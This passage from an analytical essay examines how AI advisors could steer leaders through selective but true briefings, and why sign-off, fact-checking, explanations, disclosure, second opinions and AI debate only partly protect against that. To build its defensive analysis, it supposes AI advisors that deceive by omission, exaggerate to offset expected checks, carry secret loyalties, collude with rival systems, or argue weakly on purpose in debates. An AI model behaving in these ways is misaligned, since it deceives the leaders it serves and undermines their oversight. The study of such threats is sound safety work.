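Comparing AI advisors with human ones also helps temper alarm, but human advisors set a low standard. Democracies have survived bad advice that contributed to terrible decisions. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying heavily on an Iraqi defector known as Curveball. The defector later told the Guardian that he had invented the story because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein's government. The Bush administration had other reasons for the war and might have gone ahead without him. Still, two countries' intelligence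 services passed on his lie, perhaps because it matched what many people there already believed.

Massive deference may also come sooner than the critic expects. Shaw and Nave's participants often followed the chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles that many of them could have solved alone. The officer who said "the machine said it was okay" was defending a plan whose flaw the team had already found. People sometimes defer long before events become too complicated for them to understand, because deferring is easier or because the advisor is usually right.

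The essay also has weaknesses. Its AI has to pursue one goal for a month and influence a chief of staff, a think tank and a crowd of constituents without anyone noticing. No published experiment has shown anything close to this. The argument about falling behind also applies better to routine work than to rare decisions. A politician can let an AI summarize bills at full speed and still spend a week looking into an accusation against a trusted aide, though there might not be time for that during a border crisis.

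The author considers what would happen if someone harmed by the lie came to the politician's office to object, and expects the politician to treat the objection as one argument against many. That seems likely if the politician still believes the six reports are independent. But if the aide can show that all six came from the same AI, the politician has only one claim to weigh against the aide's denial.

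## Human sign-off, fact-checking, explanations and disclosure

A government worried about its AI advisor will probably begin with familiar precautions, such as having a person make the final decision, checking the advisor's facts, asking for its reasons, and warning the leader about its possible motives. But Soviet officers developed reflexive control for use against enemy commanders, who already decide for themselves, distrust what they read, and want reasons before they act. Most of these precautions would therefore give a leader habits the method was designed to work around.

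### Human sign-off

Requiring a human to approve every important action protects against a machine that acts on its own, but much less against one that advises. In reflexive control, the target decides voluntarily, so the controller is trying to obtain the leader's signature. When the neighbor's service wants to prevent mobilization, it doesn't need a signature, because the approval rule doesn't apply if the leader takes no action.

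The United States and China discussed such a rule in November 2026. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China said more loosely that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America found no mention of Bessent's version in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Even if followed exactly, Bessent's wording would rule out an automatic attack but not one that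 a president ordered after reading a slanted briefing.

American military policy may have a similar gap. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it doesn't cover systems that analyze intelligence or rank courses of action for a commander. They think officials have neglected these systems because of a mistaken assumption that human judgment stays intact when a system only shapes a decision. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) read the directive more broadly, as requiring human involvement whenever the military uses AI in operations. They still worry that when AI ranks, frames and narrows information, it limits the judgment of people who formally keep full authority.

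Neither work contains measurements, but psychologists have studied the problem since the 1990s under the name *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer that monitored the instruments. Participants with the computer missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed 3% of them. Participants with the computer also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

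Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The study didn't test the radiologists without suggestions, so it can't show how much of the drop in accuracy the wrong suggestions caused.

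Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied a task closer to a national security decision. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little, as many ministers probably do, relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most.

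### The Minab school strike

The most serious recent dispute about human sign-off concerns a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran. Two cruise missiles hit the school on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that, as of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

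Most of what the public knows about AI's part in the Minab strike comes from unnamed officials. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation whose sources had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still labeled the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir, then recommended it as a target. Some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site.

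Other officials described almost the opposite failure. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, the software produced a correct warning and people overrode it. Both accounts could be true, since staff in a hurry might accept only the parts of a system's output that speed up their work.

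Some headlines have claimed more than the evidence supports. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only AI in its title, but its summary lists reliance on Palantir's system, outdated intelligence and reduced civilian-harm staffing as causes. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's Claude reportedly ran inside Maven at the time of the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Nobody has publicly shown that Claude had any part in selecting the target of this strike.

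Several facts that would settle the dispute are still unknown: whether staff working by hand would have caught the error, which was in the records before Maven used them; how long the person who approved the strike looked at the file; and whether that person saw an alert. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings by November 26. It also notes that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner without any significant use of AI, killing 290 people.

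In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human made the final decision on Minab, though this was his own assessment and not the result of an inquiry. If he is right, human sign-off was in place, and the person who approved the attack believed that the school was a military facility. There is no sign that anyone steered this decision, so Minab isn't a case of reflexive control. But reflexive control also depends on a person with full authority acting on a false image of the situation that nobody corrects in time.

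### What sign-off still prevents

Human approval has prevented disasters when the human had information that the machine didn't. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. That expectation didn't come from the satellite system, so the system's error couldn't affect it.

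Naming a decision-maker may also make that person more careful. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one accountable person for every engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. But accountability can't help much if that person has too little time to check the AI's output, and Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military operators have only an "exceedingly small" window to review what the systems give them.

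Requiring a leader's approval also limits how much damage an advisor can do at once, because each harmful order needs another signature. Governments should therefore keep the rule to protect against AI that acts, but to protect against AI that advises, they would at least have to extend it to inaction. Every few days, the leader could sign a dated decision *not* to mobilize that includes the estimated chance of attack. This wouldn't correct a false estimate, but an advisor could no longer prevent mobilization just by keeping the subject off the agenda.

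### Fact-checking

Fact-checking works well against false claims. In experiments by Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the UK, fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

An advisor can steer a leader without making false statements, though, and the theory predicts that a capable one will mostly avoid them if it knows that someone is checking. Evidence from social media suggests how much influence fact-checking can miss. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated how Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated in early 2021. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered willingness more per view, but relatively few people saw them. Unflagged posts that raised doubts about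 vaccines lowered it 46 times as much in total. One of the most widely seen was a newspaper's accurate report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination.

The figure of 46 depends on how many people saw each kind of post, so it doesn't apply to a briefing with one reader. But a briefing can contain a close equivalent of the story about the doctor. A fact-checker in the leader's office would approve a true report of canceled leave at the border without asking how often armies cancel leave for exercises. In the earlier example with ten warning signs, fact-checking would prevent the false alarm in only 17% of exercises, because in the rest the advisor can find three true signs to report.

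Checking a briefing is also hard in practice, because few people have clearance to see the intercepted messages behind it, and many of its most important sentences, such as "this looks routine", are judgments that nobody can look up.

Fact-checking is most valuable when an advisor would struggle to mislead a leader using only true statements. If armored divisions are crossing the border, no selection of accurate reports will make that look like a training exercise, so the advisor has to lie or give up. One proven lie may also end the leader's trust in the advisor, whereas an omission can always pass for an error of judgment.

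Checkers could do more if they also asked what the briefing left out. If a checker finds that the other seven of the ten warning signs are absent, the leader's estimate should fall from 59% to about 8%. But the checker then needs a list of signs written by someone other than the advisor, and has to read some of the original reports. That is closer to redoing the advisor's job than to checking its facts, so it takes a lot of work, and offices short of time will tend to skip it.

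### Explanations

Developers often try to make AI safer by having it explain its advice, so that users can reject bad reasoning. But Lefebvre defined reflexive control as transmitting the reasons for a decision, so a leader who demands reasons is asking for what a controller wants to supply. A reason is also more useful to the controller than a recommendation alone, because the leader can repeat the reason to the cabinet.

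Experiments partly support this. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately misleading explanations on 1,192 people, who judged, among other things, whether news headlines were true. The AI's wrong verdicts changed beliefs more when they came with a deceptive explanation than when they came with none, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people.

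In five experiments with 731 people, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had an AI suggest the way out of a maze. People relied less on its wrong answers when given explanations, provided that the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check than to work out. For example, someone can follow a highlighted path and see that it runs into a wall.

Suppose an AI advisor tells a leader that a neighboring country won't attack soon, because it has always called up reservists before attacking and hasn't done so now. The leader can see that the conclusion follows, but would need a historian and an intelligence service to check the premises. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations were much less persuasive when they were logically invalid. Leaders may therefore be fairly safe from advisors that argue badly, but they won't find a logical flaw when an advisor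 reasons soundly from selected facts.

A November 2026 experiment separated an advisor's reasons from its decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For each dilemma, three AI advisors replied:

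| Advisor | Decision | Reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | The one the person's values favored | From the person's values | 31% |
| Decision-aligned | The one the person's values favored | From the competing value | 29% |
| Reason-aligned | The opposite one | From the person's values | 40% |

When asked which advisor they would want to consult about a similar decision, participants most often picked the one that argued from their own values for the opposite choice. For someone who cared most about friendship, it might recommend skipping the party because friendships last longer if people don't overextend themselves. A controller seeking mobilization would use a similar approach with a leader who cares most about peace, arguing that a strong show of force is the best way to keep the peace rather than telling the leader to care less about it.

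The result is at most suggestive. Park and colleagues measured whom people wanted to ask, not whether the advice changed anyone's mind. They also inferred each person's favored decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" recommendation already. Only one of the three advisors offered that recommendation, so the other two split the choices of everyone who wanted the expected one. Wanting to hear a challenge is also healthy in a leader. The preference disappeared when participants chose advisors for new tasks without seeing the replies first.

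In those later tasks of the same experiment, participants refused all three advisors 12% of the time when they would only consult the AI, and 38% of the time when it would act for them in the same situations. Reluctance to let an AI act makes sense, but reflexive control works through consultation, which participants refused much less often.

Explanations are still useful, mainly to people other than the leader. A general who sees that the case for waiting rests on the reservists can point out that the neighbor's standing army is large enough to attack without them. Staff can also keep the explanations and compare them. If an advisor's reasons change every week while its conclusion stays the same, it probably didn't reach the conclusion through those reasons. The danger is that a leader feels safer simply because the advice came with reasons.

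### Labels and declared interests

Disclosure ought to do better, because reflexive control normally depends on hiding what the controller wants. What matters is which facts the leader learns.

Learning that a text came from an AI seems to do little to change how persuasive it is. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than 90% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved. A leader with an AI advisor already knows it is an AI, so a label would add even less.

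A leader learns more from a statement about the advisor's interests, but such a statement can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisors who could examine the jar more closely gave them suggestions. The estimators earned more for accuracy, but some advisors earned more when the estimates were high.

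These advisors suggested about $20 on average when they knew that the estimators wouldn't hear about this incentive, and about $24 when they knew that the estimators would. Estimators who were told about the incentive discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough. Their average estimate was about $18.10, compared with about $16.80 for estimators who weren't told, and they made larger errors and earned less money.

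Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisors may have expected listeners to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate, or they may have felt that it was acceptable to mislead a listener who had been warned. In the first case, the advisor has the higher rank of reflection.

Later experiments have had mixed results. The same three researchers found the effect again in 2011, but Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters titled the 2013 paper on their experiment *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that disclosure can improve advice when advisors are free to turn down the conflicting incentive, because many turn it down so that they have nothing to disclose. In a 2013 paper with Cain, they also found that people who learned of an advisor's interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow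 it, partly because they didn't want to imply that the advisor was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private.

That last problem may be smaller with AI, because a leader is unlikely to worry about insulting a computer. Exaggeration could still occur if a human controls the advisor and knows about the disclosure. A more basic problem is that disclosure requires someone who knows about the interest and is willing to declare it. A vendor that sells advertising can say so, but it can't disclose a habit of the AI's that it hasn't noticed, and anyone who built a secret loyalty into the AI won't mention it.

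### Warnings during the conversation

The strongest result for disclosure comes from an experiment published in October 2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Smith, Eslami and colleagues built a chat interface that flags manipulation as it happens. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marks each reply that uses a manipulative tactic. Clicking the tag highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it may be affecting the user, and the hidden goal it may serve.

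In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they had chosen, such as managing money. The chatbot had instructions to push everyone toward a harmful belief without revealing that it had an agenda. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought the belief was, before and after the conversation.

| Measure | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the harmful belief | 15.30 points | 3.30 points |
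| Average rise in confidence | 11.15 points | 10.73 points |
| Trust in the chatbot's intentions, from 1 to 7 | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Rating of the advice as biased, from 1 to 7 | 4.30 | 5.55 |

The warnings therefore removed 78% of the shift. A remaining shift of about three points would change a leader's decision only if the leader were already very close to the threshold. The warnings affected people's stated intention to follow the advice less than they affected people's opinion of the chatbot, so some people may have distrusted it and still planned to follow part of its advice.

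Even after the warnings began, participants seldom challenged the chatbot's motives. About 40% of the messages from people using DISARM contained no resistance. They argued with the substance of the advice in 28% of messages and questioned the chatbot's agenda in fewer than 5%. Leaders who learn that an advisor is slanted might likewise go on debating its points one by one, and so stay on the subjects it chose.

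DISARM's interface read a plan in which the chatbot wrote down the tactic it was about to use and its hidden goal. A government would struggle to reproduce this advantage. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify manipulation from the text alone and gave up. Two of the researchers independently labeled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels hardly matched theirs, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11.

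The interface also looked for tactics that appear in a reply's wording, such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. If a briefing leaves out the field hospitals near the border, there is no phrase to highlight. An advisor that steers a leader by choosing what to include might therefore receive no tags, and the leader could take that as a sign of honesty.

The experiment also did not include an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the warnings helped people tell good advice from bad or just made them resist whatever the chatbot recommended. In a border crisis, a leader who ignores a sound warning of attack is no better off than one who believes a false reassurance. The people who used DISARM also got the notice, the tags and the explanations together, so it isn't clear how much the tags added to the first plain warning.

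Still, no other precaution discussed here has reduced steering nearly as much in a test. DISARM probably worked better than the disclosure in the coin-jar experiment because it named a specific goal and tied it to specific sentences, instead of announcing a general conflict of interest and leaving people to guess how much to correct for it. A government that runs its own advisor might be able to read the system's written reasoning and build something similar, if that reasoning is an accurate record. The DISARM experiment is much less reassuring about advisors whose reasoning is hidden or misleading.

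### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act goes beyond disclosure and bans some manipulation. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

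Parts of this ban fit reflexive control well. It covers harm to people other than the one manipulated, as when a misled minister makes a bad decision about hospitals. A regulator also doesn't have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behavior, because the effect is enough. But it is unclear from the words "purposefully manipulative" how far the ban covers a habit that a system picked up in training. It is also uncertain whether accurate but selective briefings count as a deceptive technique. A regulator would also have to show that the leader would otherwise have decided differently, which is very hard to do for a single decision.

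These questions hardly matter for the mobilization case, because Article 2 excludes AI systems from the whole Act where they are used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor operates them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and according to the Act's preamble, international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. The ban could therefore protect a chief executive deciding whether to close a factory or a health minister planning a vaccination campaign, but it would not cover an AI advisor that a defense ministry used only to brief its leader on troops at the border. A government that wanted equivalent protection in that case would have to write it into national law or its contract with the supplier.

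## Second opinions and rival advisors

A leader who doubts an advisor can ask another for a *second opinion*. With AI, a leader can put the same question to three companies' systems in a few minutes. How much protection this gives depends on whether the first advisor can predict the second one's answer, on each advisor's goals, and on how often the two make the same mistakes.

### When the advisor expects to be checked

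In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) model an advisor that wants a particular decision and knows that the decision-maker may also consult a second AI. The advisor can predict the second AI's answer, because anyone can ask a widely available system the same question. But it must make its recommendation before it knows whether the decision-maker will consult the second AI.

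The decision-maker in this model takes a weighted average. Let m be the number of brigades a leader expects to send to the border before hearing any advice, S the advisor's recommendation and P the second AI's. The weights a and b measure how far the leader trusts each of them compared with the leader's own expectation. The leader then sends

(m + aS) / (1 + a) without the second opinion, and

(m + aS + bP) / (1 + a + b) with it.

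Suppose the leader expects to send no brigades, the advisor wants 10, and the second AI would say 0. The leader trusts each of them as much as their own expectation, so a and b are both 1. Liu and Sinchaisri's formula for the advisor's best recommendation gives these results:

| Chance that the leader consults the second AI | Advisor recommends | Leader sends without consulting | Leader sends after consulting |
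|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 10 | |
| 50% | 23.1 | 11.5 | 7.7 |
| 100% | 30 | | 10 |

If the leader never consults the second AI, the advisor recommends 20 brigades, which the leader averages with 0. If the leader always consults it, the leader averages the recommendation with two zeros, so the advisor recommends 30. The leader sends 10 brigades either way, so a second opinion only makes the advisor exaggerate more when the advisor can predict it and knows the leader will seek it.

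When the leader consults the second AI half the time, no single recommendation from the advisor produces 10 brigades both with and without that consultation. The advisor's average squared miss is largest if the leader consults the second AI 60% of the time. However, this uncertainty hurts the advisor more than it helps the leader. If the second AI is right that the border needs no extra brigades, a leader who consults it half the time still sends 9.6 on average.

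A second opinion helps more when the leader trusts the second AI more. If b is 4 instead of 1, the advisor recommends 24 brigades, and the leader sends 12 without the second opinion and 4 with it. A second opinion also helps more when it is hard to predict. If the leader always asks for one, but the second AI is equally likely to recommend 0 or 10, the advisor's best recommendation is 25, and the leader sends either 8.3 or 11.7. An advisor can offset only the part of a second opinion that it can predict, which is a reason to seek one from somebody with separate sources, such as a military attaché.

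The model's main limitation is that the leader takes all advice at face value. A real leader who expected to send no brigades, and heard 0 from one advisor and 30 from another, would probably question the second figure. If the leader ignored any recommendation above 20, an advisor that was certain to be checked could persuade the leader to send at most 6.7 brigades. Second opinions may therefore work mainly by forcing a biased advisor to exaggerate until someone notices. An advisor that makes only true statements may also be unable to find facts alarming enough to justify 30 brigades.

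An advisor can exaggerate less if the leader trusts it more. If a is 4 and b is 1, it can recommend 15 brigades instead of 30 and still get 10, even if the leader always checks. Komov's technique of division would work similarly, by lowering the leader's trust in everyone else.

### The City Manager Game

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment with 69 people, as part of a university course assignment. Participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant program. They then saw advice labeled as coming from the city's own AI, a personal AI or a human expert, and could revise their forecasts. The researchers had fixed all the advice beforehand, so no live AI was involved.

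When participants saw advice from both AIs, their final forecasts fitted a weighted average with 35% on their own first forecast, 37% on the city's AI and 28% on the personal AI. These weights are fairly close to the equal weights in the brigade example.

In some rounds, the researchers tried to make participants more accurate by having the city's AI offset the personal AI's error. For example, if the personal AI was 40 too low, the city's AI was 40 too high. The average error was 24.9 with offsetting advice and 30.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an advisor can steer people despite a second opinion.

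Its results on who asks for a second opinion may be more useful. In ten rounds, participants could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed a code within a few seconds. They got the advice 51% of the time when the code had four characters and 25% of the time when it had ten. But individuals were much more consistent than they would have been by chance. In the two rounds with four-character codes, 28 people never got the advice, 12 got it once and 29 got it both times. If everyone had been equally likely to get it in each round, the numbers would have been about 17, 34 and 18.

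An advisor that knew these people's habits would usually have known whether they would check. The same could be true of a leader who always asks for a second opinion about troop movements but never about the economy.

### Advisors with opposite aims

The second AI in Liu and Sinchaisri's model has no aims of its own. An advisor whose aims oppose the first advisor's can protect a leader better than a neutral one, because it gains by revealing what the first left out.

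In the courtroom model, an advisor who wants mobilization can use a well-designed alarm to get it in 60 out of 100 situations, although only 30 of them are attacks. Suppose a rival who wants to prevent mobilization can also investigate. The rival looks for a reassuring sign that is present in every exercise that sets off the alarm and in nearly every attack. The sign lowers the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack to just under 50%, so the country hardly ever mobilizes. The first advisor can then get mobilization in some of these cases by revealing more about them, and the rival can respond in the same way. One of them always has a reason to reveal more until the leader knows for certain which situations are attacks, and the country then mobilizes in exactly those 30.

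If the second advisor also wanted mobilization, neither advisor would have a reason to improve on the original alarm, and the country would still mobilize 60 times.

This example illustrates a more general result by the economists who devised the courtroom model. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that more competition tends to bring out more information if each side can investigate anything, including whatever the other side is looking into. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) offers some experimental support. In its laboratory test, two rivals who revealed information in turn revealed more in total than a single persuader did.

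Companies that compete for a government's business may also reveal more about their products, but perhaps not everything. In the model in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each competitor discloses more as the number of competitors grows, but they disclose everything only as that number approaches infinity. A government is more likely to have three or four suppliers.

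Competition between advisors can help even if they aren't exact opposites. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that several misaligned AIs can serve a user about as well as a perfectly aligned one if the user's goals are close to a weighted average of the AIs' goals. Its example is a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by different drug companies. Each AI favors its sponsor's drugs, but the biases cancel out if all the relevant companies take part.

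In the mobilization case, suppose one advisor treats an attack on an unprepared country as three times as bad as a needless mobilization, and another does the reverse. A leader who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad is halfway between the advisors, so the condition holds. It fails if both advisors differ from the leader in the same direction. Sycophancy could easily cause this, because every company's system might lean toward reassuring a leader who dreads war.

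The main proof also assumes that the companies fix in advance how their systems will converse, and that the user knows this and responds in the best possible way. Few leaders could do that. In a more practical version, the user tests all the AIs, then uses only the one that serves them best. The companies then compete to be chosen, which pushes them to serve the user well. But this depends on the test resembling the decisions that matter, and a leader can't test advisors on many real border crises.

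Collina and colleagues checked whether such a weighted average of goals is likely to exist. In one test, they created 100 slightly different AI personas by rewording a prompt, then had them judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted mixture of personas matched the target judgments substantially better than any single persona. This supports the condition, but finding the right mixture requires already knowing the user's goals.

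These results also assume that the advisors choose their strategies separately. Advisors that colluded could agree to leave out the same facts. Two companies' systems might both benefit if the leader relied more on AI, for example, and neither would then gain by pointing out the other's mistakes on that subject. Two copies of one model wouldn't need an agreement, since they would share any hidden goal or secret loyalty.

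### When different systems make the same mistakes

Agreement between independent advisors is strong evidence, because they would make the same mistake only by coincidence. Language models, however, seem to share mistakes much more often than coincidence would explain.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A leader who consults the two best systems available may therefore be choosing two that fail on the same questions.

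More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The number of independent judges that n judges are worth is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.56, three judges are worth about 1.4. However many more judges a leader added at the same correlation, the total would never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.8. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 estimates from different small models were worth only 1.65 independent ones.

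Suppose two AI systems each answer 8% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.6% of the time, and a leader who heard them agree could be more than 99% sure of the answer. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong 4.8% of the time, and hearing them agree would lower the leader's risk of error from 8% to about 5%, which is useful but much less than it seems.

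Taking a vote among many systems doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, often because one option was especially tempting. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly 98.4% of the time, but the vote could not identify which one.

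In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5%. That is more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A government that measured only how often two systems fail together would therefore underestimate how often all the systems fail together.

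Some of the evidence is encouraging. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while those of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. Hossain and colleagues also found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9, but raised the accuracy of a majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% without the others.

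The study closest to a leader's question about the neighbor is *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested forecasts of real events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events that forecasters on the website Metaculus had already predicted. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure overstates how much reasoning the models share, because every model's error depends on the same outcome. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

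More importantly, all three models overestimated the chance that the event in question would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If they did the same when asked whether a neighbor would attack, a leader could hear three similarly inflated estimates. The Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than any of the models. All three models are now old, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current systems.

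None of these studies involved deliberate steering. If a spy or an executive has slanted one company's system, there is no particular reason to expect a rival company's system to be slanted the same way. A second opinion should therefore work better against a secret loyalty in one model than against planted websites that both systems read, or against habits that most developers train into their models.

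Giving a second AI advisor access to the original sources may matter more than getting it from a different company. If it is given only the first AI's briefing, it can criticize the argument but can't detect that a satellite report is missing. A second copy of the same model that reads the original reports could at least find the omission, unless its training leads it to leave out the same report.

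### AI debate

Showing people a second opinion may not be enough to improve their decisions. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes two experiments in which second opinions from other people, given on every AI-assisted decision, did not reliably make participants more accurate. People may also need to hear the advisors answer each other's arguments.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise very capable systems. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which answer is right. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Recent experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong.

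Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were skeptical. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised the share of correct judgments from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single consultant, the share went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The consultant did the most harm when it argued against people who were already right, only 49% of whom still had the right answer at the end. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of all consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates. Debate may have helped them mainly by keeping them from abandoning a correct belief.

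In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a larger study by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant made no clear difference. With only two possible answers, guessing would have been right half the time, so debate moved people from worse than chance to slightly better, which is modest accuracy for deciding whether to mobilize.

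Carro and colleagues also found that discussing a debate after watching it didn't improve people's accuracy. Combining their separate answers, with more weight given to confident ones, produced 65.3% accuracy, the best result for human judges in the study. A leader who has ministers watch a debate between AIs should perhaps ask for their written judgments before they discuss it.

Weaker AI judges benefited much less consistently than people did. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. A leader too busy to follow a debate can't safely assume that another AI will judge it well.

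The experiments' setup also favored debate, because one side always had the correct answer to defend. In a border crisis, both advisors might argue over whether the neighbor will attack this week when the real danger is an attack next month. Debating copies of one model may also share a hidden aim. The copy assigned to argue against that aim could then deliberately argue poorly, and the leader would think the other side had won fairly.

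### Multiple advocacy and the devil's advocate

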